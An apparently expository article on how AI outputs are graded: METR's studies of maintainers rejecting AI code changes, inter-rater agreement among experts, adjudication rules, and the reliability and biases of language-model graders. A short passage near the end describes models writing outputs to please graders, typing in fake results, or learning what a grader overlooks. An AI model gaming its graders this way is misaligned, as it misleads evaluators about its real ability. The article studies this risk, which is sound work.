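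*Research Update* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts at 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. METR's staff then read 15 of its submissions and judged whether a maintainer could accept them without substantial extra work. A submission passed only if it had no missing functionality, inadequate tests, poor documentation, formatting errors or other problems with the code. All 15 failed, including the four that had passed the developers' tests.

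One of those four did not do the job correctly. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a submission that had passed the tests, compared with 1.3 hours for the original developers to do an average task from scratch. METR warned that the sample was small and that nobody should take the absolute numbers too seriously.

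In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which real maintainers reviewed AI-written changes. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 drawn from real software projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes covering 95 tasks. The changes came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest from late 2025, and most of the changes had passed the benchmark's automated tests. The maintainers also read 31 changes that had failed, and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one of 27 tasks.

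The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. A model whose work was as good as accepted human work would therefore not have scored 100% with these reviewers. Some of the rejections probably reflect differences of taste, and standards may also have shifted.

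METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers would accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 50%. Scores based on the maintainers' decisions were on average 35 percentage points below the automated scores before this correction and about 24 points below after it. Even after the correction, roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests would not have been good enough. The division assumes that reviewers reject good AI-written code as often as good human code, which seems reasonable when they don't know who wrote it. METR acknowledges that maintainers may have recognized some of the human changes, which would make the assumption less reasonable.

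A more lenient standard made little difference. METR also counted the changes that maintainers judged to be more than 80% of the way to acceptable. About 85% of the human changes met this standard, but the models' scores were still only about half of what the automated tests suggested. So maintainers' fussiness about final details can't fully explain the gap.

Some of the study's conditions favored the models. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, a fault that its own reviewers had found in 14 of the 15 submissions in 2025. The changes were also much smaller. The human versions averaged about 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study. But the agents were at a serious disadvantage because they had one attempt and no chance to respond to feedback, while a human developer usually gets comments from a reviewer, revises the code and submits it again. The study therefore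 compared first drafts by AI with human changes that a project had already accepted. METR thinks that better prompting could fix many of the remaining faults, and it does not interpret the gap as a limit on what the models can do.

A single pass line also hid some progress. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, the acceptance rate barely rose, but many changes that would earlier have failed the automated tests now failed only for code quality, which is an improvement for a developer willing to tidy up the code. METR also found that acceptance by maintainers rose about ten points a year more slowly than automated scores, but this evidence was weak, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR looked only at models that were the best available when released.

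### Correct, repairable or usable as delivered

People use graded results to support at least three kinds of claim. One is that a model's answer is correct in principle, meaning the central idea works and any remaining faults are routine to fix. Another is that the answer is usable after repair, so a competent person would save time by starting from it. The strongest is that someone can use the answer as delivered.

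To support a claim that AI can find new proofs, a proof need only be correct in principle. First Proof's pass line is close to this, since it allows bad writing and any error that an expert could fix without supervision. A system can solve a problem even if its notation is clumsy. But the referee must be an expert, because only an expert can tell a routine omission from a missing idea. Abouzaid and colleagues found that AI solutions often explained the easy parts in detail and passed quickly over the hardest steps, sometimes stating that a claim followed from "standard arguments". A non-expert could easily take the gaps in such a proof to be harmless.

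Whether an answer is usable after repair is mostly a question about time. It helps if

reading time + repair time < time to do the work from scratch

METR's 2025 study gives a rough example. Developers needed about 78 minutes for an average task, and repairing a submission that had passed the tests took 26, so the submission would save time if a developer could read it and find its faults in less than 52 minutes. For all submissions, including those that failed the tests, the average repair time was 42 minutes, which leaves 36. Some submissions could therefore have saved time even though none was usable as delivered. The real saving was probably smaller, because METR's reviewers could see the human solution when they estimated the repair times.

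In mathematics, reading the answer can take the most time. Moskowitz reports that some correct solutions in First Proof's second batch were so strange or clumsy that mathematicians needed hours to decipher them, and Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organizers, named the difficulty of checking as one of the main findings. A rating of "minor revisions" means that the fault is easy to fix once found, but it doesn't show how long finding it took, and a user without a referee must find it alone. Anyone claiming that AI speeds up mathematical research would therefore need to record reading times as well as verdicts.

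A company that wants to replace a worker, or let an agent change its software without review, needs work that is usable as delivered. For these uses, the standard should include documentation, citations and an honest account of what is missing, because nobody will add them later. Automated test scores alone can't show that work meets this standard. In 2025, when leading models scored 70–75% on SWE-bench Verified, METR thought it unlikely that these models could fully resolve 75% of real requests.

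What counts as usable depends on the user. The projects in METR's 2025 study have hundreds of contributors and need strict rules so that strangers can work on one another's code. A researcher who wants to run a script once may not care about documentation, and may find a change usable if it passes its tests. Many users can also send work back with comments. For them, METR suggests that future studies let the reviewer and the agent go back and forth, and record how long it takes to reach a finished change.

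## How far do human experts agree with one another?

When a task has no answer key, evaluators usually treat an expert's verdict as the truth. They have good reason to, because a chemist or a lawyer can recognize a sound solution that the rubric's writers didn't anticipate, and can often tell a minor error from one that invalidates the answer. Developers also test language-model graders against expert grades, so weaknesses in the expert grades carry over to the automatic ones.

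Experts who read the same work often disagree about it. Some of First Proof's referees did, and METR's maintainers rejected many changes that their own projects had accepted. In 2014, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent 166 papers to two separate committees, and one committee rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted, as Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues recount in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026).

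### Agreement beyond chance

Percentage agreement is the share of outputs on which two graders give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it can look high for a bad reason. Two graders who fail nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads the outputs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement we would expect if each grader kept the same pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

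Suppose two graders read 100 outputs. Both pass 40, both fail 30, and each passes 15 that the other fails, so they agree on 70%. Each grader passes 55 outputs in total, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.39.

On a harder task, both graders pass 2 outputs, both fail 90, and they disagree on 8, 4 in each direction. Agreement rises to 92%. But each grader passes only 6 outputs, so chance agreement is 0.06² + 0.94² ≈ 0.887, and kappa falls to about 0.29.

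The 92% agreement comes almost entirely from outputs that both graders failed. Of the ten outputs that at least one grader passed, both passed only two. The success rate is 6% according to either grader alone, 2% if both must pass an output, and 10% if one pass is enough. This matters for tests of dangerous capabilities, where successes may be rare and evaluators care most about those few outputs.

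Kappa depends on the pass rate, so equally careful graders can get a lower kappa on a test where few outputs succeed. This makes it risky to compare kappa between tests. Some studies use related measures, such as Krippendorff's alpha, which works with more than two graders and can count near misses as partial agreement. Another is the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in numerical scores comes from differences between the outputs and how much comes from the graders.

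### Physicians and other professionals

OpenAI's HealthBench tests models on 5,000 health conversations. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Physicians also judged whether models' answers met particular criteria, and OpenAI released those judgments. Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 60,896 of the judgments in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026). The judgments came from 186 physicians and covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the cases.

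Nearly all the cases had exactly two physician graders, who agreed about 78% of the time. But the physicians passed 77% of what they graded, and at that rate they would agree about 65% of the time by chance, so kappa is a little below 0.4.

OpenAI measures agreement with the macro-F1 score, which treats one grader's verdicts as correct, calculates separately how well another grader identifies the passes and the fails, and weights the two results equally. A lopsided pass rate therefore inflates it less than it inflates the share of identical verdicts. In a random sample of 3,000 examples, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found a macro-F1 of 0.681 between physicians. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, OpenAI put agreement between physicians at 55–75%. That range is close to the macro-F1 scores for individual themes (0.57 to 0.73), so it probably shouldn't be read as the share of identical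 verdicts.

OpenAI's GDPval covers professional work from 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation compare a model's work with a human professional's, without labels, and call it a win, a tie or a loss for the model. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, score these verdicts as 1, 0.5 and 0 and define the agreement between two graders as

A = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

where H₁ and H₂ are their scores. Average agreement was 71%. A win and a tie count as half agreement under this formula, and graders who picked among the three verdicts at random would reach about 56%. In a further check, experts looked again at comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. In 23% of their ratings, they judged that the model's work was actually better.

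Random disagreements between graders mostly cancel out in GDPval's headline results because there are so many comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues collected three outputs per model for each of 220 tasks and had three people grade each output, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. The result for a single task is much less reliable, and no number of comparisons would remove a preference that most graders share, such as a liking for attractive slides.

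### Law, science and security

Legal graders have long disagreed with one another. *SoK*, a survey of legal grading (Nagl, 2026), describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The intraclass correlation for a single professor's grades was only 0.58. In a recent benchmark of German case solutions, the correlation for a single blind reviewer was 0.63.

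Tests of AI on legal work produce similar results. For *Legal Research Bench* (2026), three attorneys graded 341 rubric items from 45 model responses. They agreed with the majority verdict on 83.4% of items, with a kappa of 0.644. If each attorney's own vote counted toward the majority, all three agreed on only about half of the items, because a two-to-one split still counts as 67% agreement. Nagl instead treats the kappa as a measure of agreement between pairs of attorneys. If the 83.4% also measures agreement between pairs, all three agreed on about three quarters of the items.

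In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practicing lawyers scored model-written legal work or chose between two versions. A lawyer's preferred quality level matched the majority choice of the others in 66.2% of cases. The lawyers usually saw different texts written to the same quality level, so some of this disagreement may come from differences between the texts.

In science, raters disagree even about published research. Three experts who answered multiple-choice questions appraising 24 papers on microbes and cancer reached an alpha of only 0.34, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026). In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), human raters, not all of them experts, reached a kappa of about 0.2 when judging whether astronomers had since "substantially resolved" a research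 question.

In *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025), two of the researchers used written rubrics to grade models' answers about software security. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.41 on 237 answers and 0.42 on another 365. Disagreement about the severity of a flaw can be even larger. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) describes a bug report that got a severity score of 8.1 out of 10 on Huntr, a platform that pays people for finding flaws, and 3.5 in the US National Vulnerability Database. The paper also notes that no benchmark records how far independent assessors disagree on a given bug report. Without that information, if a model matches the official severity half the time, nobody can tell how many of the mismatches are the model's mistakes.

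### Slips, unclear rules, thresholds and real disputes

These figures combine disagreements with quite different causes, and each calls for a different remedy.

Some disagreements are slips, such as when a grader overlooks a sentence, misreads a number or clicks the wrong box. The cleanest way to measure slips is to give the same person the same output twice, which nobody did in the HealthBench data. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies again, and for one borderline diagnosis they repeated their own verdict only 53% of the time.

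Averaging is a good cure for slips because independent errors tend to cancel. If one grader's reliability is *r*, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of *n* graders as

Rₙ = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Starting from the professors' 0.58, averaging three graders' scores would give 0.81 and averaging 17 would give 0.96, which is what the 1968 study found for all 17.

Graders can disagree because a rubric is unclear, even when none of them makes a mistake. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had three examiners grade 15 answers to Thai bar-exam questions, all with the same official regulation and model solution. On two of the three questions, alpha was 0.75. On the third it was −0.34, which pulled the overall figure down to 0.36. The disagreement came from three answers that reached the right conclusion without citing a decisive section of the law. One examiner considered the reasoning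 unusable and gave them 1, 1 and 2 points out of 10, while the others gave between 6 and 8. The regulation doesn't specify how serious such an omission is. The overall alpha is very uncertain with only 15 answers, but it rises to 0.73 when those three are excluded.

Averaging doesn't help much here. One answer received scores of 1, 7 and 8. The mean of 5.3 would put its reasoning in the "acceptable" band, where none of the examiners thought it belonged. A larger panel would produce a more stable mean, but that mean would depend on how many examiners read the regulation strictly. Adding a sentence to the regulation is the better remedy.

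Clearer instructions seem to help graders agree. Nagl describes a German mock exam, graded on an 18-point scale, in which the spread between graders fell from 5.25 points to 2.94 when they had a scoring scheme. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) reports excellent agreement among legal experts who graded one legal issue at a time. But a detailed rubric can make experts agree on the wrong thing, for example by giving points for every issue mentioned and none for judging which ones matter.

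Graders can also see the same flaw and understand the rubric in the same way but set different thresholds. Three experts scored outputs from 0 to 100 for *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities. On one set of outputs, their average scores were 62.9, 62.1 and 51.2. The panel's average is about 59, but without the strictest expert it would be 62.5. A difference like this has little effect on a ranking if the same experts grade every model, but it can decide whether a model reaches a fixed pass mark, such as 60. Exam boards try to reduce such differences by having examiners grade the same few scripts and compare scores before they grade the rest.

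Little of the disagreement in HealthBench comes from some physicians being consistently stricter or more lenient than others. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts to differences between physicians, and removing the votes of seven outlier physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Most of the variation was specific to particular combinations of answer, criterion and physician.

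Finally, the field may be divided. Two competent historians or economists can weigh the same evidence differently without either making a mistake. An average is most misleading here. If half the field accepts a method and half rejects it, a poll of 1,000 experts will produce a very precise score of 50%, although nobody believes the output is half right. Readers would learn much more if the report showed the split.

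For HealthBench, physicians separately labeled the conversations by type of uncertainty. Graders disagreed in 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Perhaps physicians who know that the evidence is unsettled can still agree on whether an answer conveys this. Graders disagreed more often, in 28.0% of cases, where the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording. Test designers can supply missing context, so this part of the disagreement looks fixable, but the labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

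### When several verdicts are reasonable

Researchers use the term *rating indeterminacy* for cases where more than one verdict is reasonable. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024) starts from the observation that differences between raters may be errors or may contain useful information. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) model how a rater's opinion becomes a recorded verdict.

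In their model, each rater has a set of verdicts they would endorse after careful thought, which may contain pass, fail or both. Lapses of attention can distort this set. If the form allows only one answer, a rater who finds both verdicts reasonable has to choose one, and the record doesn't show their doubt.

Forcing experts to choose between pass and fail can reverse a result. Suppose 100 experts read a proof with a gap. Twenty would accept only a pass, 20 would accept only a fail, and 60 consider either verdict reasonable. The proof passes by 80 votes to 20 if the 60 give it the benefit of the doubt, and fails by the same margin if they don't. The experts' opinions of the proof are the same in both cases, and the votes alone don't reveal how the 60 handled doubt.

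Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to mark every verdict they consider reasonable, or offering a "maybe" option with clear instructions for when to use it. In their simulations, one rating per item collected this way was as useful for choosing an automatic grader as three ratings from an ordinary form. The simulations rest on assumptions about how raters behave, so the method may save fewer ratings in practice. It also can't show whether a rater who marks both verdicts has found a real ambiguity or just doesn't know enough to decide.

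Nagl explains that under German law, an examiner must not mark a defensible and consistently argued answer as wrong, even if the reference solution reaches a different result. The examiner can still give it fewer points for weak reasoning.

### What graders know and how long they take

Knowing who wrote an output can affect how graders score it. Nagl cites evidence that grades in the German state law exams differ by candidates' gender and the origin of their names. First Proof and METR therefore did not tell their graders who wrote each output. In the first stage of their study, Akarajaradwong and colleagues mixed answers from eight AI models with those of 42 people, copied them into the same kind of answer booklet, and did not tell the examiners that any models had taken part.

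Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that graders may have recognized some models by their style, even with names removed. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Length can also influence graders. When Yang and colleagues reversed which of two legal texts was longer, they estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better version was associated with length. Some of that association may be legitimate, because thorough legal work is often longer.

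Fatigue is another likely source of error in long grading jobs. Some exam boards hide scripts with known scores among the others to catch examiners whose standards drift. Random ordering, which Yang and colleagues used, also helps. Without it, graders might all reach the same model last, when they are tired.

Expert time is expensive, which limits how many of these precautions a test can use. An expert's first review of a GDPval task took 109 minutes on average, worth about $86 at typical wages. Starace and colleagues found that grading a single PaperBench replication can take tens of hours. At 20 hours each, having three experts grade one attempt at each of the 20 papers would take 1,200 hours. Many tests therefore use only one or two graders, and a majority vote can't settle a disagreement between two.

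### Turning conflicting grades into one

Majority voting is the simplest form of adjudication. *Legal Research Bench* used the majority verdict of three attorneys. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five researchers graded each item independently, and the median was used when no verdict had a majority. With three graders and a pass-or-fail verdict, the third vote matters only when the first two disagree. Collecting it only in those cases would take about 2.2 grades per item instead of three, at HealthBench's rate of disagreement.

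Voting is a poor way to handle rare insight. If one of three referees finds the fatal error in a proof, the other two can outvote the only person who is right. Discussion lets that referee show them the error, but it also lets a senior or confident grader win without a good argument, and Nagl notes that graders tend to move toward a grade they have already seen. Graders should therefore record independent verdicts before they talk, and evaluators should keep those verdicts so that readers can see how much the discussion changed them.

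In some tests, a senior person has the final say. First Proof's editors made the final decisions on its proofs, and in the software security study the senior author settled the conflicts. This makes it easier to apply one standard throughout, but with an initial kappa of about 0.4, much of the result may depend on one person's opinion.

A stricter option than majority voting is to use the lowest grade. Suppose each of three graders wrongly passes 10% of bad outputs and wrongly fails 10% of good ones, and their errors are independent. Majority voting reduces both error rates to 2.8%. Using the lowest grade passes only 0.1% of bad outputs but fails 27% of good ones. Neither rule corrects a mistake that all three graders make.

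The Thai answer with scores of 1, 7 and 8 has a median of 7, a mean of 5.3 and a lowest grade of 1. With a pass mark of 5, it fails only if the lowest grade is used. The cautious choice of grade also depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who wants to rely on a proof should worry most about a false pass. In a test of whether a model can help with a dangerous task, the cautious choice is the highest grade, because a false fail could make the model look safer than it is.

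## Can a language model replace the expert grader?

An expert can take tens of hours to grade one PaperBench attempt, but the automatic grader that Starace and colleagues built does it for about $66. Such savings are a reason to leave the grading to a model, as FrontierScience did for its research problems, but the scores are then only as accurate as the model's grading.

### How a model grades an answer

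A language-model grader works from a prompt in which the test's designer gives the task, the output, the rubric, the form the verdict should take and often a reference answer. PaperBench's grader gets the paper, the full rubric, the one requirement it has to judge, and the submission. Submissions are often too long for a model to read at once, so the grader first ranks the files by relevance and reads only the top ten. To judge whether the code looks correct, it gets the source code but not the results. To judge whether the results match the paper's, it gets the results but not the source code, so plausible code can't make up for a wrong number.

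The designer also has to choose between grading item by item and grading the whole output at once. PaperBench's grader judges every item separately, an average of 416 per paper. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents software that also grades one criterion at a time, because when a model judges several qualities together, its judgment of one may affect its judgment of the others. Its grader can also report that it is unable to assess a criterion instead of guessing. Grading the whole output takes a single request and costs much less.

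Graded examples in the prompt can help a little. On a college chemistry exam, five examples raised Autorubric's agreement with the human graders from 78.0% to 80.7% of 819 verdicts. The examples corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong.

Some designers have a model grade each output several times, or have several models vote. Repetition reduces random errors, as it does with human graders, but there may be few to reduce. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six graders mark the same exam answers three times. The graders repeated their own scores exactly in 73% of cases, and averaging the three rounds left the main results unchanged.

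Someone has to compare the grader's verdicts with an expert's. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the comparison measures sensitivity, the share of good outputs that the grader passes, and specificity, the share of bad outputs that it fails. Both depend on which expert's verdict counts as correct, because experts disagree. A grader needs this comparison even if its scores are consistent. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) found in *Learning to Judge* that GPT-4o and other models of its generation reproduced their own scores much better than they matched people's. The correlation between the models' scores and human scores was 0.8 to 0.9 for conversations but below 0.3 for summaries of biomedical papers.

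### What an F1 score of 0.83 means

Starace and colleagues checked PaperBench's grader with a separate test, JudgeEval. It consists of partial attempts to reproduce five papers, some made from scratch and some adapted from the original authors' code. Human experts graded every rubric item, and the researchers compared several models' grades with theirs. OpenAI's o3-mini reached an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing.

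F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of items passed by the grader that the experts also passed. Recall is the share of items passed by the experts that the grader also passed. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A good F1 score is some evidence that a grader's individual verdicts are reliable, but it can hide a serious bias in the published score. Suppose the experts pass 100 items. A grader that also passes 100 items, 83 of which the experts passed, has a precision, recall and F1 of 0.83. A grader that passes 141 items, including all 100 that the experts passed, has a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 1, which also gives an F1 of 0.83. The first grader gets the total right, but the second inflates it by 41%.

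The o3-mini grader was right on 83% of items, which means about 70 errors in an average rubric. If false passes and false fails are about equally common, most of them cancel out in the total. OpenAI's o1 was slightly better, scoring 0.84, but it cost $830 per paper, more than 12 times as much as o3-mini. GPT-4o-mini cost $8 and scored 0.59. Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini, acknowledged that it was less accurate than an expert, and expected later models to do better.

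### One rubric or many small questions

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organization RAND, compared five ways of using a model as a grader. The simplest gives the model the experts' rubric and asks for one score. The second first has a model rewrite the rubric in more detail. The third asks about each item on the experts' list separately and adds up the results. In the fourth, a model breaks the rubric into subcriteria, and a program fits their weights to artificial examples. The fifth uses the program DSPy to revise the prompt repeatedly until it does well on such examples.

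The researchers tried these methods on school essays, responses to harmful requests, answers to specialized biology questions, and transcripts of AI agents doing a biology task. Experts had already graded all of them. The table gives the average distance between GPT-4.1's score and the experts', as a percentage of the scale.

| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | Biology agents |
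|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' rubric, one score | 13.4 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Rubric rewritten by a model | 13.1 | 43.6 | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| Item by item | – | – | 14.4 | 8.6 |
| Subcriteria written by a model | 13.6 | 23.5 | – | – |
| Prompt revised by DSPy | 20.2 | 46.9 | 12.2 | 18.8 |

The single rubric was best or nearly best everywhere. RAND's headline figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from comparing the single rubric on stronger models with the same method on weaker ones, namely GPT-4.1 nano and Prometheus, an older open model trained specially for grading. It does not measure the single rubric's advantage over the other four methods.

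The results are also only weak evidence against PaperBench's item-by-item approach. On the biology answers, where the experts' lists had up to 22 items, asking about each item separately helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones, but most of these differences were within the margin of error. The methods that went badly wrong used software to rewrite the experts' rubric or the prompt, whereas people wrote PaperBench's small items together with the papers' authors. It seems safer to leave the experts' rubric alone than to have a model try to improve it.

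Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with small groups of nonexperts. Its error was 3 points lower than that of three administrative assistants on essays and 1.5 points lower than that of three research assistants on the biology answers, though the second difference could be due to chance. The model cost less than a thousandth as much. This is a decent case for replacing nonexpert graders, but not for replacing experts, and Dev and colleagues urge designers to check automatic graders against experts in the field before using them. The biology answers came from Mistral-7B, a small, old model whose mistakes are probably easier to spot than those of current models.

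### Proofs that look rigorous

Proofs are a harder test for a grader. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour et al., 2026) collected proofs written by five models for 272 university-level problems. Forty-eight people with PhD-level training spent more than 1,000 hours grading them, and seven models then graded the same proofs. Scores ran from 0 to 1, and a proof needed at least 0.9 to pass, the score for sound reasoning with a small gap in the explanation.

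The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2%, GPT-5.2 Pro 74.1% and Llama 4 Maverick 90.2%. DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is close to the experts' because its errors largely cancel out. It passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had passed, which makes about 128 false passes and 83 false fails in every 1,000 proofs. On a harder set of problems, where only 20% of the proofs were good, the same error rates would raise the pass rate to 49%.

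GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest grader overall, passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, even though its average error was only 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. A small scoring error can turn a fail into a pass, as when a proof that deserves 0.75 is given 0.9.

One proof was supposed to show that a certain function leaves every rational number unchanged, but it assumed this along the way. A human expert gave it 0.5. All seven model graders missed the circularity, and several gave the proof full marks. A panel of these models would also have missed it, however many times they voted.

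Gonzalez and colleagues also gave the graders two kinds of rubric. The expert rubric allowed standard graduate-level theorems, while the course rubric penalized advanced theorems used without proof. GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the human scores was 0.69 with the expert rubric and 0.67 with the course rubric. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that a grader's own habits largely override the rubric. That may be too strong, because the human experts used only the expert rubric and nobody knows what a correct grade under the course rubric would have been. The published prompt contained the rubric and the proof to be graded but no reference proof, and this omission may matter more than the rubric's wording.

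### Interchangeable graders and graders that collapse

Lin's repeated-grading experiment used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. The six graders were one of OpenAI's cheaper models and one of Anthropic's, each at three levels of reasoning effort, and these six had also written the answers. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, differences between graders explained 0.2%, and the rest came from particular combinations of answer and grader. Stronger models from the same companies gave nearly the same scores. As a check, Lin included an empty answer sheet, which always got zero, and the official answers, which averaged 99%.

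Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions. When graders had the official answer but not the detailed criteria, the intraclass correlation between them barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.888. Without the official answer, it fell to 0.628, and scores rose by about 7% of full marks. Grading still worked for a math question, probably because the models could solve it themselves.

*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi et al., 2026) compared model and human marks on a computer-vision exam taken by 570 students, each graded by two people. On a 35-point scale, the best model's marks were on average 1.64 points from the mean of the two human marks, while the two humans differed by 2.61 points. This comparison favors the model, because averaging two marks removes some of the noise. But if human errors are independent, a third person would be about 2.3 points from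 the mean, so the model still did better.

The researchers then added a short instruction to be harsh, which told the grader to give flawed work the "MINIMUM defensible score" and included the sentence "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." This contradicted the rubric, which required partial credit. With the instruction, 14 of 17 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) were off by at least 8 points, and Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B gave almost every student zero. In two runs the researchers checked by hand, 20% and 43% of the submissions marked zero had explanations that listed partial credit. Leading closed models became harsher but remained usable. GPT-5.5's error, for example, rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points.

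On a second exam, with 1,038 students, the same instruction made ten of the open-weight models worse and seven better. Those seven had been giving scores that were too high, and the harsher grading happened to offset this. A designer who tested the instruction only on that exam might have concluded that it improves grading.

Both studies can be right because they varied different things. Lin changed the model but kept reasonable instructions, while Habibullah and colleagues changed the instructions and included small, older models. The share of variance due to the choice of grader applies only to the graders tested. If Lin had added a seventh grader that gave everything zero, the choice of grader would have become one of the largest sources of variation. A grader is a model together with its prompt, and swapping one capable model for another may be safer than adding one sentence to the instructions.

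The two studies even agree that the reference solution matters. When Habibullah and colleagues removed the guidelines or the breakdown of marks from the prompt of a cheap Gemini model, its average error changed by at most 0.12 points. But when they removed the reference solution, its marks went from 1.78 points too low to 3.30 points too high.

No human marked the exam answers behind Lin's 0.2%, so the figure shows only that the graders agreed with one another, and they could all have been wrong in the same way. Claude Opus 5 gave nearly the same scores as Lin's other graders, but in the computer-vision exam it was 3.54 points from the human marks, more than twice as far as the best model. The 0.2% is also limited evidence because most of Lin's questions had an official answer. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models apply 931 expert-written criteria to research reports by three AI systems.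 OpenAI's system scored 62% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader and 77% with Gemini 3 Flash. The two graders disagreed on about 28% of the criteria that involved critical analysis, twice as often as on those about listing facts or going into depth.

### Length, tone, family and flattery

Researchers have found that language-model graders can favor long answers, confident answers and answers they generated themselves. Most of the evidence on length and self-preference comes from tests in which a model picks the better of two answers. Grading against a rubric may be less vulnerable to these biases.

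In Lin's data, longer answers to the same question scored higher, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But Claude Sonnet 5's answers were more than twice as long as those of OpenAI's model, and the two models averaged almost the same score. The likely explanation is that an answer covering more of the rubric is both longer and better. A grader can also fail to notice padding. Rao and Callison-Burch asked Gemini 3 Flash to classify the length of chatbot replies, and it identified 70% of those that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long.

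*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) lists confident tone among the known biases. This bias would also fit the QEDBench results, since Gonzalez and colleagues describe graders rewarding proofs that look rigorous but contain errors. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were 0.36 too high on average. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody gave the graders confident and hesitant versions of the same proof. In complex analysis, some graders were harsher than the experts, who accepted familiar steps without a full derivation.

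Recent evidence offers mild reassurance that graders don't favor their own model family. Lin found that OpenAI's graders gave OpenAI's answers 0.874 on average and Anthropic's 0.886, while Anthropic's graders gave OpenAI's answers 0.861 and Anthropic's 0.864. With one model per family, though, a preference could have offset a real difference in quality. In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison, both graders ranked Google's research system first, and its lead over OpenAI's was smaller when Google's own model was the grader.

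Outputs written to please the grader are harder to study. PaperBench guards against them by hiding the rubric and rerunning the code on a fresh machine to tell real results from numbers the model typed in. Starace and colleagues call for tests with deliberately deceptive submissions. The risk is greater when developers also train on a grader's verdicts, and Rao and Callison-Burch show that rubric scores can serve as a training reward. A model trained this way may raise its score by improving at the task or by learning what the grader overlooks. The obvious way to find out which has happened is to have experts grade the new model's outputs.

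### Correcting the pass rate

If evaluators know a grader's sensitivity and specificity, they can calculate what its errors do to a pass rate:

observed pass rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

A grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones. A model whose true pass rate is 10% therefore appears to pass 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 27% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 50% appears to pass 55%. The weaker model's measured rate is almost three times its true rate, and two thirds of its passes are false. The gap between the two models shrinks from 40 points to 28. When a model's true rate is above 67%, the same grader underestimates it, because false fails outnumber false passes.

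Solving the equation for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction turns an observed 27% into (0.27 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7 = 10%, which is the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) adapted it to language-model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

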